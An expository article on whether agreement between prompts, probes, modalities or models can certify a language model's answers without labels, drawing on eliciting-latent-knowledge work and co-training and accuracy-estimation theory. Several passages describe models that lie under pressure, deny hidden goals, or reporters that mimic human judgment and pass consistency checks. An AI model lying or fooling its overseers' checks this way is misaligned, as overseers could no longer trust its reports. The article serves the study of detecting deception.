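# Agreement between independent views as an unsupervised signal of model truthfulness

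## The problem of reading a model's beliefs without labels

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its answers can be false because it has learned something wrong, or because its training or instructions push it to say something other than what it internally represents as true. People can count the false answers only if they know the right ones. When they don't, some researchers get answers to the same question from several sources and treat agreement among them as a sign that they have read the model's beliefs correctly. This is one approach to unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model's best answers on a task without external labels.

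Suppose a company asks a language model to review a long program written by another AI system and say whether it contains a flaw that would let an outsider take control of it. Any such flaw is too subtle for the company's engineers to find or rule out. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a model learns to judge code from an engineer's labels and then encounters failures that the engineer cannot detect. The company's model answers "yes" to two different wordings of the question, and two small classifiers that read the model's internal state also return "yes". The problem is to determine what these four answers show.

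The program may be flawed, or the model may wrongly believe that it is. If the model is wrong, all four answers could faithfully report the same false belief. The model may instead be predicting what a typical engineer would conclude from how the code looks. Or the answers might depend on something irrelevant, such as length. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used label-free methods to sort safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The methods did poorly even when the two kinds were equally common. The researchers attributed this to prominent features other than truth, such as answer length.

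### Probes, contrast pairs and AUROC

A view is any single source of answers to a question, such as a prompt wording or a probe. A probe is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes inside its layers while processing an input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the list of activations *h* at one layer and one position in the text, computes a weighted sum θ·*h* + *b*, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers use labeled examples to choose the weights θ and the offset *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. Newer probes combine many layers and positions. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained such probes on about 153,000 labeled transcripts.

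Without labels, the weights have to be chosen some other way. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used contrast pairs, in which the same question is completed once with each of two opposite answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one input ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". The two inputs differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" inputs from those of each "Yes" input, and did the same for "No". Much of what remains should concern truth. But the subtraction also leaves in place any other property that separates the two completions and belongs to "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, such as agreement with an opinion the user has voiced.

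Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains it as the chance that a score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Three true statements and two false ones make six true-false pairs, so a probe that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.1 means the probe separates the classes well but has their names reversed. Unlabeled data alone cannot show which recovered class is "true" and which is "false", a problem called label-flip ambiguity. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues reported the better of the two possible labelings, but labels are needed to determine which one is better.

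### The true answer, the belief and the statement

A method for reading a model may try to recover the true answer, the model's latent belief (what it internally represents as true), or what the model says. Friedl and colleagues give definitions that distinguish these. An answer is truthful if it states the actual value of the thing in question. It is honest if it states the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent observes, so an honest answer can be false.

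For a yes-or-no question, the three targets can agree or differ in only four ways. The table covers the case where the program is flawed, so the true answer is "yes".

| Situation | True answer | Latent belief | What the model says | What a reading can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed and honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Yes" matches all three |
| Informed and lying | Yes | Yes | No | "No" matches only the statement |
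| Mistaken and honest | Yes | No | No | "Yes" matches only the truth |
| Mistaken and lying | Yes | No | Yes | "No" matches only the belief |

Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly allow for the odd-looking case in the last row, where a model asserts something true that it believes to be false. They still count the assertion as a knowing falsehood.

Standard question-answering benchmarks score a probe's reading only against the true answer. A probe that read the model's belief perfectly would therefore lose marks in both "mistaken" rows, while one that found the truth by some other route would not. Burns and colleagues tried to recover what a model knows, as distinct from what it says, but they also measured success by agreement with the datasets' correct labels. High scores on such tests don't establish whether a probe is reading the model's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe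 What They Say?* (2026) reports that a truth probe separated true from false statements in chat format with an AUROC of 0.92 on one model and 0.99 on another, but warns that such probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure a model's beliefs separately from what it says under pressure. It gives the model a reason to lie about a fact, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the unpressured answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief; otherwise the model is scored as having "no belief" on the point. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Because the benchmark defines belief by the stability of a model's answers across prompts, it cannot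 also independently test whether stable answers reveal belief.

Other ways of establishing what a model believes work only in some cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence: a clear statement of the fact in the model's context, a change of answer when someone removes a pressure to deny it, or training that could only have succeeded if the model learned the fact. They used such evidence to build a test in which two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. Their probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts had the same structure. The company with the suspect program has no such evidence, because nothing in the context states that the flaw exists and nobody trained the model on the answer. The company can only ask the model without pressure, and that means using one of the four answers under examination as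 the standard for the rest.

A mismatch between views also doesn't establish what the model believes. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that probes often beat a model's own answers because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, not because the model was lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adds that a prompt meant to induce a lie may change the model's belief instead, and that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to deceive. The belief might then belong to the persona, the character whose answers the model simulates.

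### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of the underlying problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe. The paper describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. To forecast the footage correctly in those cases, the prediction model must represent the tampering in some form, and the problem is how to extract that knowledge.

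The obvious approach is to add a component, the reporter, that reads the prediction model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple scenarios where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the prediction model's internal variables into human concepts. For example, if the model tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

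The two reporters give the same answer to every question that people answer correctly, so their training loss on those questions is the same and the data don't favor either one. Mistakes by the human labelers favor the wrong reporter, the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not. Otherwise, the reporters differ only when tampering leaves no visible trace. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that have identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both.

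Friedl and colleagues have since proved a general version, which replaces the human with any evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method with no preference among agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that maximizes its reward under all conditions is a simulator. The first result shows that a simulator can arise but doesn't estimate how often. It also leaves room for methods that favor some agents over others by looking inside them. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly advised entrants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to "open up the black box". ARC's own work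 has since moved toward mechanistic explanations of how networks behave. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives this program about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

Probes read a model's internal activations, which is much of their appeal. But a model trained on human writing may represent what a person would conclude as well as what the model itself takes to be true. If the company's program were sound but carelessly written, two probes that tracked the engineer's likely verdict would both return "yes". They would agree with each other and with the answer to any prompt that drew on the same representation.

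### Agreement and consistency

Two views agree when they give the same answer to the same question. Answers to different questions are consistent when they obey a logical rule, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. Neither implies the other. Two prompts can both produce the answer that a program is flawed and, in response to a separate question, both produce the answer that it is safe. Two probes can also each be consistent while one classifies the program as flawed and the other classifies it as safe.

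If a probe assigns probability *p*⁺ to the "Yes" completion of a contrast pair and *p*⁻ to the "No" completion, then *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ both estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, rewards the probe for making these estimates agree. Their agreement is weak corroboration, because both come from the same probe weights applied to the same network. Christiano and colleagues also considered consistency checks for the reporter, and could not rule out a dishonest reporter that passes them.

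The evidence on agreement concerns four kinds of view, and what the views share depends on the kind. Several probes may read the same activations. Several prompts run through the same network and so draw on what it has learned. Modalities, such as the same question posed in text and as an image, enter a network differently but then usually pass through shared layers. Separate models have different weights but may have learned from much the same data.

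Answers to different prompts might agree because they all depend on a single belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases to a range of models, in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They assumed that all the answers to a case depend on one number, the model's degree of belief, and are independent once that number is fixed. For highly capable models, a belief inferred from some answers ranked the remaining ones correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In this framework the belief can be wrong, so answers can agree without being true.

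Suppose a model's beliefs are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and each of two prompts independently misreports the model's belief 5% of the time. The prompts agree on 90.5% of questions, and their shared answer is right about 80% of the time, no more often than the beliefs themselves. If the beliefs were wrong on half the questions, the prompts would still agree on 90.5% of them, but their shared answer would be right only half the time.

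### What certification would require

Canavan and colleagues point out that label-free methods are most useful where nobody can check their answers, so a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage. Agreement could certify an answer in such a setting only with a stated assumption about how the views' errors relate, a way to check that assumption without labels, and a bound on the remaining error.

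Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, note that without further assumptions, unlabeled data are compatible with any relation between the inputs and the correct labels. They assume that three views are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true label is known, knowing one view's answer doesn't help predict another's. From this they derive an estimate of the error rate, up to ambiguity over which class is which, that becomes more precise with more unlabeled examples. Two views are not enough to determine the error rate exactly.

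The belief-driven prompts above violate the assumption, because a wrong belief makes them wrong together. Steinhardt and Liang relax it to allow views that are independent given some finer variable, but that variable must determine the true label, and a fallible belief does not. If we added a third prompt of the same kind and applied their method anyway, the answers would fit the independence assumption perfectly with the belief in place of the true label, so no check on the pattern of answers could reveal the error. The method would estimate each prompt's accuracy at 95%, which is how often the prompt reports the belief correctly. Each prompt gives the true answer 77% of the time, and collecting more unlabeled questions would not narrow the gap.

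## Co-training theory and the independence assumption

Co-training, which trains a classifier from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, is also based on conditional independence, the assumption that belief-driven prompts violate. Blum and Mitchell (1998) developed it in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* to sort university web pages. A program that looks for course home pages can use two descriptions of each page, the words on the page itself and the words in links to it from other pages. Labeling pages by hand takes a lot of work, but a web crawler can easily collect unlabeled pages and their links.

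Here *x*₁ is the page's words, *x*₂ is the link words and *y* is the correct label. Blum and Mitchell assume sufficiency, meaning each view alone determines the label. Some rule *f*₁ for page words and some rule *f*₂ for link words therefore satisfy *f*₁(*x*₁) = *f*₂(*x*₂) = *y* on every page that can occur. They also assume conditional independence, meaning that among pages with the same label, the page's words carry no information about the link words. MIT's lecture slides *Information Extraction, and Partially Supervised Approaches* (2003) express this as *D*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*) = *D*₀(*y*) *D*₁(*x*₁ | *y*) *D*₂(*x*₂ | *y*). This is equivalent to drawing a label, then drawing each view separately from its distribution for that label. Blum and Mitchell found this independence somewhat plausible because different people usually write a page and the links to it.

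Sufficiency alone makes unlabeled data useful. Consider a graph whose points are page texts and link texts, with a page text joined to a link text whenever some unlabeled page has both. The correct rules agree on every page, so all the points in a connected group must have the same label, and one labeled page determines the label of the whole group. Under conditional independence, any course-page text can also occur with any course-page link text, so with enough data only two groups remain. Only four pairs of rules then never disagree: the correct pair, its reversal, a pair that always answers "yes" and a pair that always answers "no". Blum and Mitchell remark that such a strong consequence makes the assumption look less plausible.

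### From a weak rule to noisy labels

Suppose that 22% of pages are course home pages, as in Blum and Mitchell's data, and that the word "handouts" appears on 10% of pages, 60% of which are course home pages. A rule that marks a page as positive when it contains "handouts" is poor because it marks only 27% of course home pages, along with 5% of other pages.

We can still use the rule's output as labels for training a classifier on link words. By conditional independence, the rule marks 27% of the pages behind any link wording that points to course pages, and 5% of the pages behind any wording that points to other pages. Given enough unlabeled pages, a learner can therefore sort link wordings into two groups by how often the rule marks the pages behind them. By sufficiency, one group points only to course pages and the other only to other pages. The resulting classifier can be far more accurate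 than the rule. The only outside knowledge it needs is that "handouts" is more common on course pages than elsewhere, which we can learn from a few labeled pages.

Blum and Mitchell prove the general case. Let α be the share of true positives that the weak rule misses and β the share of true negatives that it wrongly marks as positive. A learner that can cope with randomly mislabeled examples can also learn from the weak rule's labels if α + β is below 1. Here the sum is 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.78. But the learner can't just fit the noisy labels as closely as possible, because the rule leaves 73% of course pages unmarked and answering "no" every time would fit its labels best. In an extended version of the paper, Blum and Mitchell solve this by weighting errors on the two classes equally. They also allow the two target rules to disagree on some pages, but still assume conditional independence.

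Without independence, the method can make errors that more data won't fix. Suppose "handouts" is also common on pages about conference tutorials, and links to those pages usually contain the word "tutorial". The rule's mistakes are then concentrated among links with that word, so the link classifier learns that "tutorial" indicates a course page. Both views then agree in wrongly classifying the tutorial pages as course pages.

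Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four universities. In each of five trials, they held out 263 pages for testing, labeled 12 (three course pages and nine others) and left the rest unlabeled. They trained one naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats words as separate clues, using the words on the pages and another using the words in links to them. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier chose from a small pool the one page it most confidently labeled a course page and the three it most confidently labeled non-course pages. They then added these newly labeled pages to the training data for both classifiers. The table gives average error rates on the test pages.

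| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "no" would give an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the error of the page classifier and the combined classifier but barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain too few words to identify a course page reliably. The experiment covers one data set and one task, and the researchers needed the correct labels to tell that the method had worked.

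In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) later measured how closely this collection of pages meets the two assumptions. For sufficiency, they measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell short of 100%, using each view alone and both together. For independence, they measured how much better one view predicted any single feature of the other, among pages with the same label, than guessing the most common value would. The two figures were 0.12 and 0.15, which they considered small enough to explain why co-training works on these pages. But both measurements use the correct labels, and they found them unreliable when only a small labeled set was available, which is the situation co-training is meant for.

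### An error bound from agreement

Blum and Mitchell's theorem shows that a learner can find a good classifier, but it doesn't turn an observed rate of agreement into an error rate. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) does this under the same independence assumption.

The argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If two views are independent given the label, the information they share can't exceed the information either has about the label. For example, two views that each answer "yes" half the time and agree on 95% of questions share about 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1. If they are independent given the label, each must carry at least 0.71 bits about it, and this bound can be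 calculated without labeled data.

To get an error rate, consider only the questions to which view 2 answers "yes". Let *a* be the share on which view 1 agrees and *d* the share on which it disagrees. Ignoring sampling error, the bound is

error of view 1 on questions whose true label is "yes" ≤ *d* / (*a* − *d*).

The same formula applies to "no". With 95% agreement on each label, the error is at most 0.05 / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 5.6%.

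Among the questions to which view 2 answers "yes", a share *q* have the true label "yes". The rest have the true label "no", and view 1 mostly answers "no" to them, so they add more disagreement than agreement. The observed surplus of agreement over disagreement, 0.90, must therefore come from the true "yes" questions, so *q* is at least 0.90. By conditional independence, view 1 has its ordinary error rate *e* on the true "yes" questions, which produces disagreements on a share *q* × *e* of all the questions to which view 2 answers "yes". That share can't exceed the total disagreement of 0.05, so *e* is at most 0.05/0.90.

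This bound is close to the worst case, since view 1 would be wrong on 5% of questions if view 2 were perfect. If the two views were equally accurate and the labels balanced, each would be wrong on only about 2.6%. The bound weakens quickly as agreement falls. At 80% agreement it is one third, and at 75% it is one half, which is no better than guessing. The full theorem includes a sampling allowance ε, which increases the numerator by ε and reduces the denominator by 2ε. This allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabeled examples and grows with the complexity of the rules. An allowance of 0.01 would raise the bound from 5.6% to 6.8%. The theorem also covers views that don't always answer, and then it limits the error on the questions they do answer. With three or more classifiers, agreement rates can give estimates of accuracy as well as upper limits.

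The theorem requires *a* − *d*, after the sampling allowance, to be positive for every label. High overall agreement doesn't guarantee this, because two views can agree often just by nearly always giving the same answer. Suppose two views each call 97.5% of programs safe and pick the remaining 2.5% at random to call flawed. They agree on 95.1% of programs, though neither view's answers depend on the code. But when one view answers "flawed", the other agrees only 2.5% of the time, so *a* − *d* for that label is −0.95 and the theorem doesn't apply. The requirement also excludes two views that always answer "safe". They agree perfectly but share no information, and there are no "flawed" answers on which to measure agreement. A company looking for rare flaws should therefore measure how often its views agree when one of them reports a flaw.

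The theorem does not resolve label-flip ambiguity. If both views swapped "yes" and "no" on every question, the agreement rates for the two labels would also swap, and the bounds would be just as good. It therefore shows only that answers match labels up to a permutation (a one-to-one renaming). With two labels, the views are either right about as often as the bound implies or wrong about that often. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a small labeled set to choose the renaming.

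The proof doesn't require *y* to be the truth, so it also holds when *y* is the model's belief. If the errors of the belief-driven prompts considered earlier are symmetric between "yes" and "no", the bound is 0.095/0.81, or 11.7%. Each prompt misreports the model's belief no more often than this, but its rate of false answers is about twice the bound.

### Expansion as a weaker condition

Co-training can succeed without conditional independence. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) describes how theorists relaxed this assumption, first to "weak dependence", which permits limited correlation between views, and then to expansion. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) introduced the expansion condition.

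Expansion concerns the examples that each classifier confidently labels positive. Among true positives, it requires that

Pr(exactly one confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)]

for some ε above zero, whatever the two sets of confident examples are. Suppose both classifiers are confident on 20% of the positives, neither on 70% and exactly one on the remaining 10%. These sets meet the condition for any ε up to 0.5. The 10% matter because a confident label from one view can serve there as a new training example for the other. If there were no such examples, training would stall.

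Under conditional independence, a tiny set of confident examples in one view is enough to train a classifier that covers nearly all positives in the other, in a single round. Expansion only guarantees that the confident set grows gradually over many rounds, so it allows views that depend heavily on each other. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view is a point in a *d*-dimensional box, and *x*₂ is a copy of *x*₁ with one randomly chosen coordinate resampled. These nearly identical views still expand, with ε on the order of 1/*d*.

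In exchange, Balcan and colleagues require classifiers that are never "confident but wrong". A classifier may decline to answer, but it must never confidently label a negative example positive. For instance, if the true positives fill a rectangle, a learner can meet this requirement by using the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples seen so far. Their theorem also assumes sufficiency. They simulated views that conflict on some examples by linking clusters of examples across two views and letting 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the links join clusters of opposite classes. Correct positive labels spread exponentially, but false ones did too after a delay, and overall accuracy eventually began to fall.

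This is a severe requirement for training a classifier. For certifying a language model's answers it is circular, because the company would have to assume that its model's confident answers are never false, which is what it wants to check.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a form of expansion that tolerates wrong labels. They study a strong student model trained on a weaker model's answers. They point out that the weaker model mislabels particular inputs every time, so its errors aren't random noise. Their condition requires mislabeled inputs to have many correctly labeled neighbors, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student that treats neighbors alike can't copy a mistake without also getting the neighbors wrong, which raises its training error. The paper shows how to check the condition on a finite sample, but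 the check requires true labels to identify which inputs are mislabeled.

### Checking probes, paraphrases and images

Two probes that read the same layer at the same position receive identical activations, so *x*₁ = *x*₂, which is Blum and Mitchell's example of an unhelpful case. In their graph, each set of activations connects only to its own copy, no groups merge, and the unlabeled data rule out no labeling. Conditional independence fails completely, because one view determines the other even after the label is known. Expansion also fails, because if both probes are confident on the same half of the positives, there are no examples on which only one is confident. Sufficiency might hold where the activations encode the true answer, but it isn't much use without one of the other conditions. Agreement between two such probes mainly shows that the training procedure gives stable results. Wang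 and Zhou note that when classifiers don't disagree, co-training degenerates into self-training, in which a classifier learns from its own labels.

A researcher could instead train the probes on different layers, or on separate halves of the neurons in one layer. These views would differ but may still be dependent, because later layers compute their activations from earlier ones and a network can spread one feature over many neurons. If the model represents the engineer's likely verdict on the program, both halves may contain it. Arbitrary splits have been unreliable on ordinary data sets. Du and colleagues randomly divided the features of 30 data sets into two views, 20 times each, and co-training produced a significant improvement on 137 of the 600 splits. The successful splits tended to have more sufficient and more independent views, but the researchers needed labels to establish this.

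When a model answers two paraphrases of a question, mistakes caused by wording, such as overlooking a "not", may be close to independent, but mistakes caused by a false belief are not, because the same belief affects both answers. Co-training also assumes sufficiency, meaning that each view is enough to determine the right answer. That assumption fails on the same questions, because neither wording reliably gets the right answer from a model that has the fact wrong. Blum and Mitchell justified independence by pointing out that different people wrote their two views. This reasoning doesn't apply to paraphrases, because the same network answers both even if different people write them.

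Paraphrases can still be useful in training. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each math problem and a reworded version several times, and used the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. After training on a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 93.7% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, compared with 89.8% when the majority labels came from the same wording and 87.3% when it was trained with correct labels. On the harder MATH500 test, the figures were 81.2%, 79.8% and 82.6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels still come from the model being trained and remain partly entangled with it. The neighbor condition of Lang and colleagues suggests that the benefit should be limited to errors that depend on wording. A question that the model gets wrong in only one wording has correctly answered neighbors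 to learn from, but a false belief may make the model's answers wrong in every wording.

Text and image inputs look more like the views Blum and Mitchell had in mind when they suggested combining the video and audio of a television broadcast, or a robot's camera, sonar and laser sensors. However, those instruments record different physical signals. A model processes a typed question and an image of that question differently, but both contain the same words, so the image adds no evidence about the answer.

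That difference can undermine sufficiency. In *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), image input lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points for nearly every model on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, and several models lost more than 60 points on GSM8K. But almost all the models did better with images on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, where the images came from real documents. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models transcribed rendered passages almost perfectly yet used them differently from the same passages in raw text, so misreading isn't always the explanation. Some mistakes are therefore specific to one modality, and agreement between text and image is evidence against those mistakes.

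Independence still fails for mistakes that arise in the layers both inputs share. If a model learned a false fact in training, that fact can affect its answers to both a typed question and a picture of the same question. The views are more separate in *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), which includes yes-or-no questions about chess positions presented as a natural image, a generated diagram or text. A model that misreads a piece in the image is unlikely to misread the text as well, but a mistaken idea of what the question means would affect its answers in all three formats. Theory for multimodal co-training also depends on independence. In *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025), agreement is a better guide to the true label when the modalities are closer to conditional independence. How close they are for a given model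 has to be measured.

If the company also showed its model a screenshot of the suspect program, an answer that differed from the one it gave for the text might reveal a mistake in reading the code. But if the model was predicting what a typical engineer would conclude, it would probably give the same answer both times, because an engineer would see the same code in the screenshot and the text.

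## Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

With a third conditionally independent view, agreement rates give an estimate of each view's error rate instead of only an upper limit. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the estimate for views that answer yes-or-no questions.

Let *e*ᵢ be the share of questions that view *i* gets wrong, *e*ᵢⱼ the share that views *i* and *j* both get wrong, and *a*ᵢⱼ the share on which they agree. Two views agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong, so

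*a*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ + 2*e*ᵢⱼ.

This holds for any two views, but without labels we can measure only the left side. If the views make errors independently, *e*ᵢⱼ equals *e*ᵢ × *e*ⱼ and the equation becomes

2*a*ᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*ᵢ)(1 − 2*e*ⱼ).

The quantity 1 − 2*e* is 1 for a view that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

Suppose two views agree on 74% of questions. The left side of the equation is then 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% (0.8 × 0.6), 84.6% each, or 100% and 74%. More questions would measure the agreement rate more precisely but would not determine which pair of accuracies is correct.

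With three views there are three equations for three unknowns. Suppose views 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, views 1 and 3 on 66%, and views 2 and 3 on 62%. The left sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except view 1:

(1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.8, and view 1 is wrong on 10% of questions. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so views 2 and 3 are wrong on 20% and 30%.

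The error rates also affect how reliable a shared answer is. These three views would all agree on 51% of questions, and 98.8% of their shared answers would be right. A unanimous answer is much less reliable when the label is rare. If only 1% of programs were flawed, a unanimous verdict of "flawed" would be right just 46% of the time.

Small errors in the agreement rates can greatly change the estimated accuracies. In a sample of 1,000 questions, the agreement between views 2 and 3 could by chance be 59% instead of 62%, which would lower the estimated error of view 1 from 10% to 3.8%. The problem is worst for views close to guessing, because the calculation then divides by a number near zero.

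The formula can also fail when errors are conditionally independent, because errors may be more common on one label than on the other. Suppose 10% of programs are flawed, and three views each miss half the flaws, independently, but never raise a false alarm. Each view is wrong on 5% of programs, and any two are wrong together on 2.5%, ten times the rate the formula assumes. Any two agree on 95% of programs, so the formula estimates each error rate at 2.6%, about half its true value. An estimator for rare flaws therefore needs a separate error rate for each label.

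### Choosing between two solutions

In the worked example, 1 − 2*e*₁ could also be −0.8, which gives error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. This label-flip ambiguity arises because reversing every answer leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell resolve this ambiguity by assuming that every view is wrong on less than half the questions. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, need only assume that most views beat chance. If view 3 were wrong on 70% of questions instead of 30%, it would agree with view 1 on 34% and with view 2 on 38%. These rates are below 50%, which separates view 3 from the other two, and the assumption that most views beat chance then implies that views 1 and 2 are the ones that do.

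This is a mild assumption for classifiers trained on correct labels. It is less safe for language models on questions chosen because people usually get them wrong, since models that learned from human writing may get most of them wrong too.

Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the assumption. Reversing the labels turns a collection in which 10% of programs are flawed into one in which 90% are, so a company that knows flaws are rare can reject the reversed solution. With three or more options, the pattern of answers can determine each view's accuracy even if every view does worse than random guessing, as Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*.

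For example, if three independent views answer questions with four options, any two agree on 28% of questions whether each view is right 10% or 40% of the time. But all three agree on 8.2% of questions in the first case and 8.8% in the second, so enough questions would distinguish the two. The proof assumes that each view spreads its wrong answers evenly over the other options. If many views favor the same wrong option, that option can look like the right one.

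### Estimators that assume conditional independence

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each view, which lists how often the view gives each answer for each true label. It can therefore handle views that miss many flaws but rarely raise false alarms.

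Expectation maximization (EM) starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority answers. It treats the guesses as correct and computes each view's confusion matrix, then uses the matrices to recompute the probability of each label on each question, giving more weight to views that seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. As Jaffe and colleagues note, EM is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum of the likelihood, so a different starting guess may lead to a different answer. The solution with the highest likelihood isn't always the best, either. When Rozza and colleagues used a single answer from each language model, they found a degenerate solution with a higher likelihood than the useful one.

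Jaffe and colleagues replace this search with a spectral method, which works from the covariances between the views' answers. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, then 2*a*ᵢⱼ − 1 is the average product of two views' answers. The covariance subtracts the product of the two views' average answers, which removes the agreement that arises only because both views usually give the same answer. Under conditional independence, what remains is

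(1 − *b*²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

Here π is a view's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" questions and its accuracy on "no" questions. The number *b* is the share of questions whose true answer is "yes" minus the share whose true answer is "no". Each covariance is again a product of one number per view, so three views that differ from guessing are enough to recover those numbers, apart from their sign. A view's accuracy on each label can then be calculated from its number, *b*, and how often it answers "yes". If *b* is unknown, Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from how the views' answers vary together in groups of three, or try many values and keep the one that best fits all the answers.

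They prove that the error of these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* unlabeled questions, so quadrupling the number of questions halves the error. The error in *b* would shrink no faster even with the true labels. In simulations with ten independent classifiers, the error in *b* fell as predicted. They also trained ten classifiers to pick out gamma rays in a physics data set of 19,000 examples, giving each classifier its own 200 training examples. A vote weighted by the estimated accuracies did better than a majority vote. It also beat an earlier spectral method in all 30 runs, by about 2 percentage points on average. However, weighting votes well is easier than estimating accuracy, because it depends mainly on how the views compare with one another.

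The three-view method of Steinhardt and Liang also covers graded measures of error, such as log loss, which penalizes a confident mistake more than a hesitant one. It applies the method of moments to the scores that each view gives every class. Unlabeled data provide the averages of these scores and of their products across two or three views. Under conditional independence, these averages depend only on how common each class is and on each view's average scores when each class is the true one. Solving the resulting equations gives the expected loss without assuming anything about the shape of the score distributions.

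The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² for an error of ε. It also grows when one class is rare or when the views barely distinguish between classes, but not with the number of parameters in the model. Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images that each combined three pictures of the same handwritten digit, taking every third pixel from each picture. They trained a classifier on 10,000 such images and altered the brightness of 10,000 test images by increasing amounts. The method estimated the classifier's loss accurately throughout, even when the change was large, but the images had been built so that the three views were conditionally independent.

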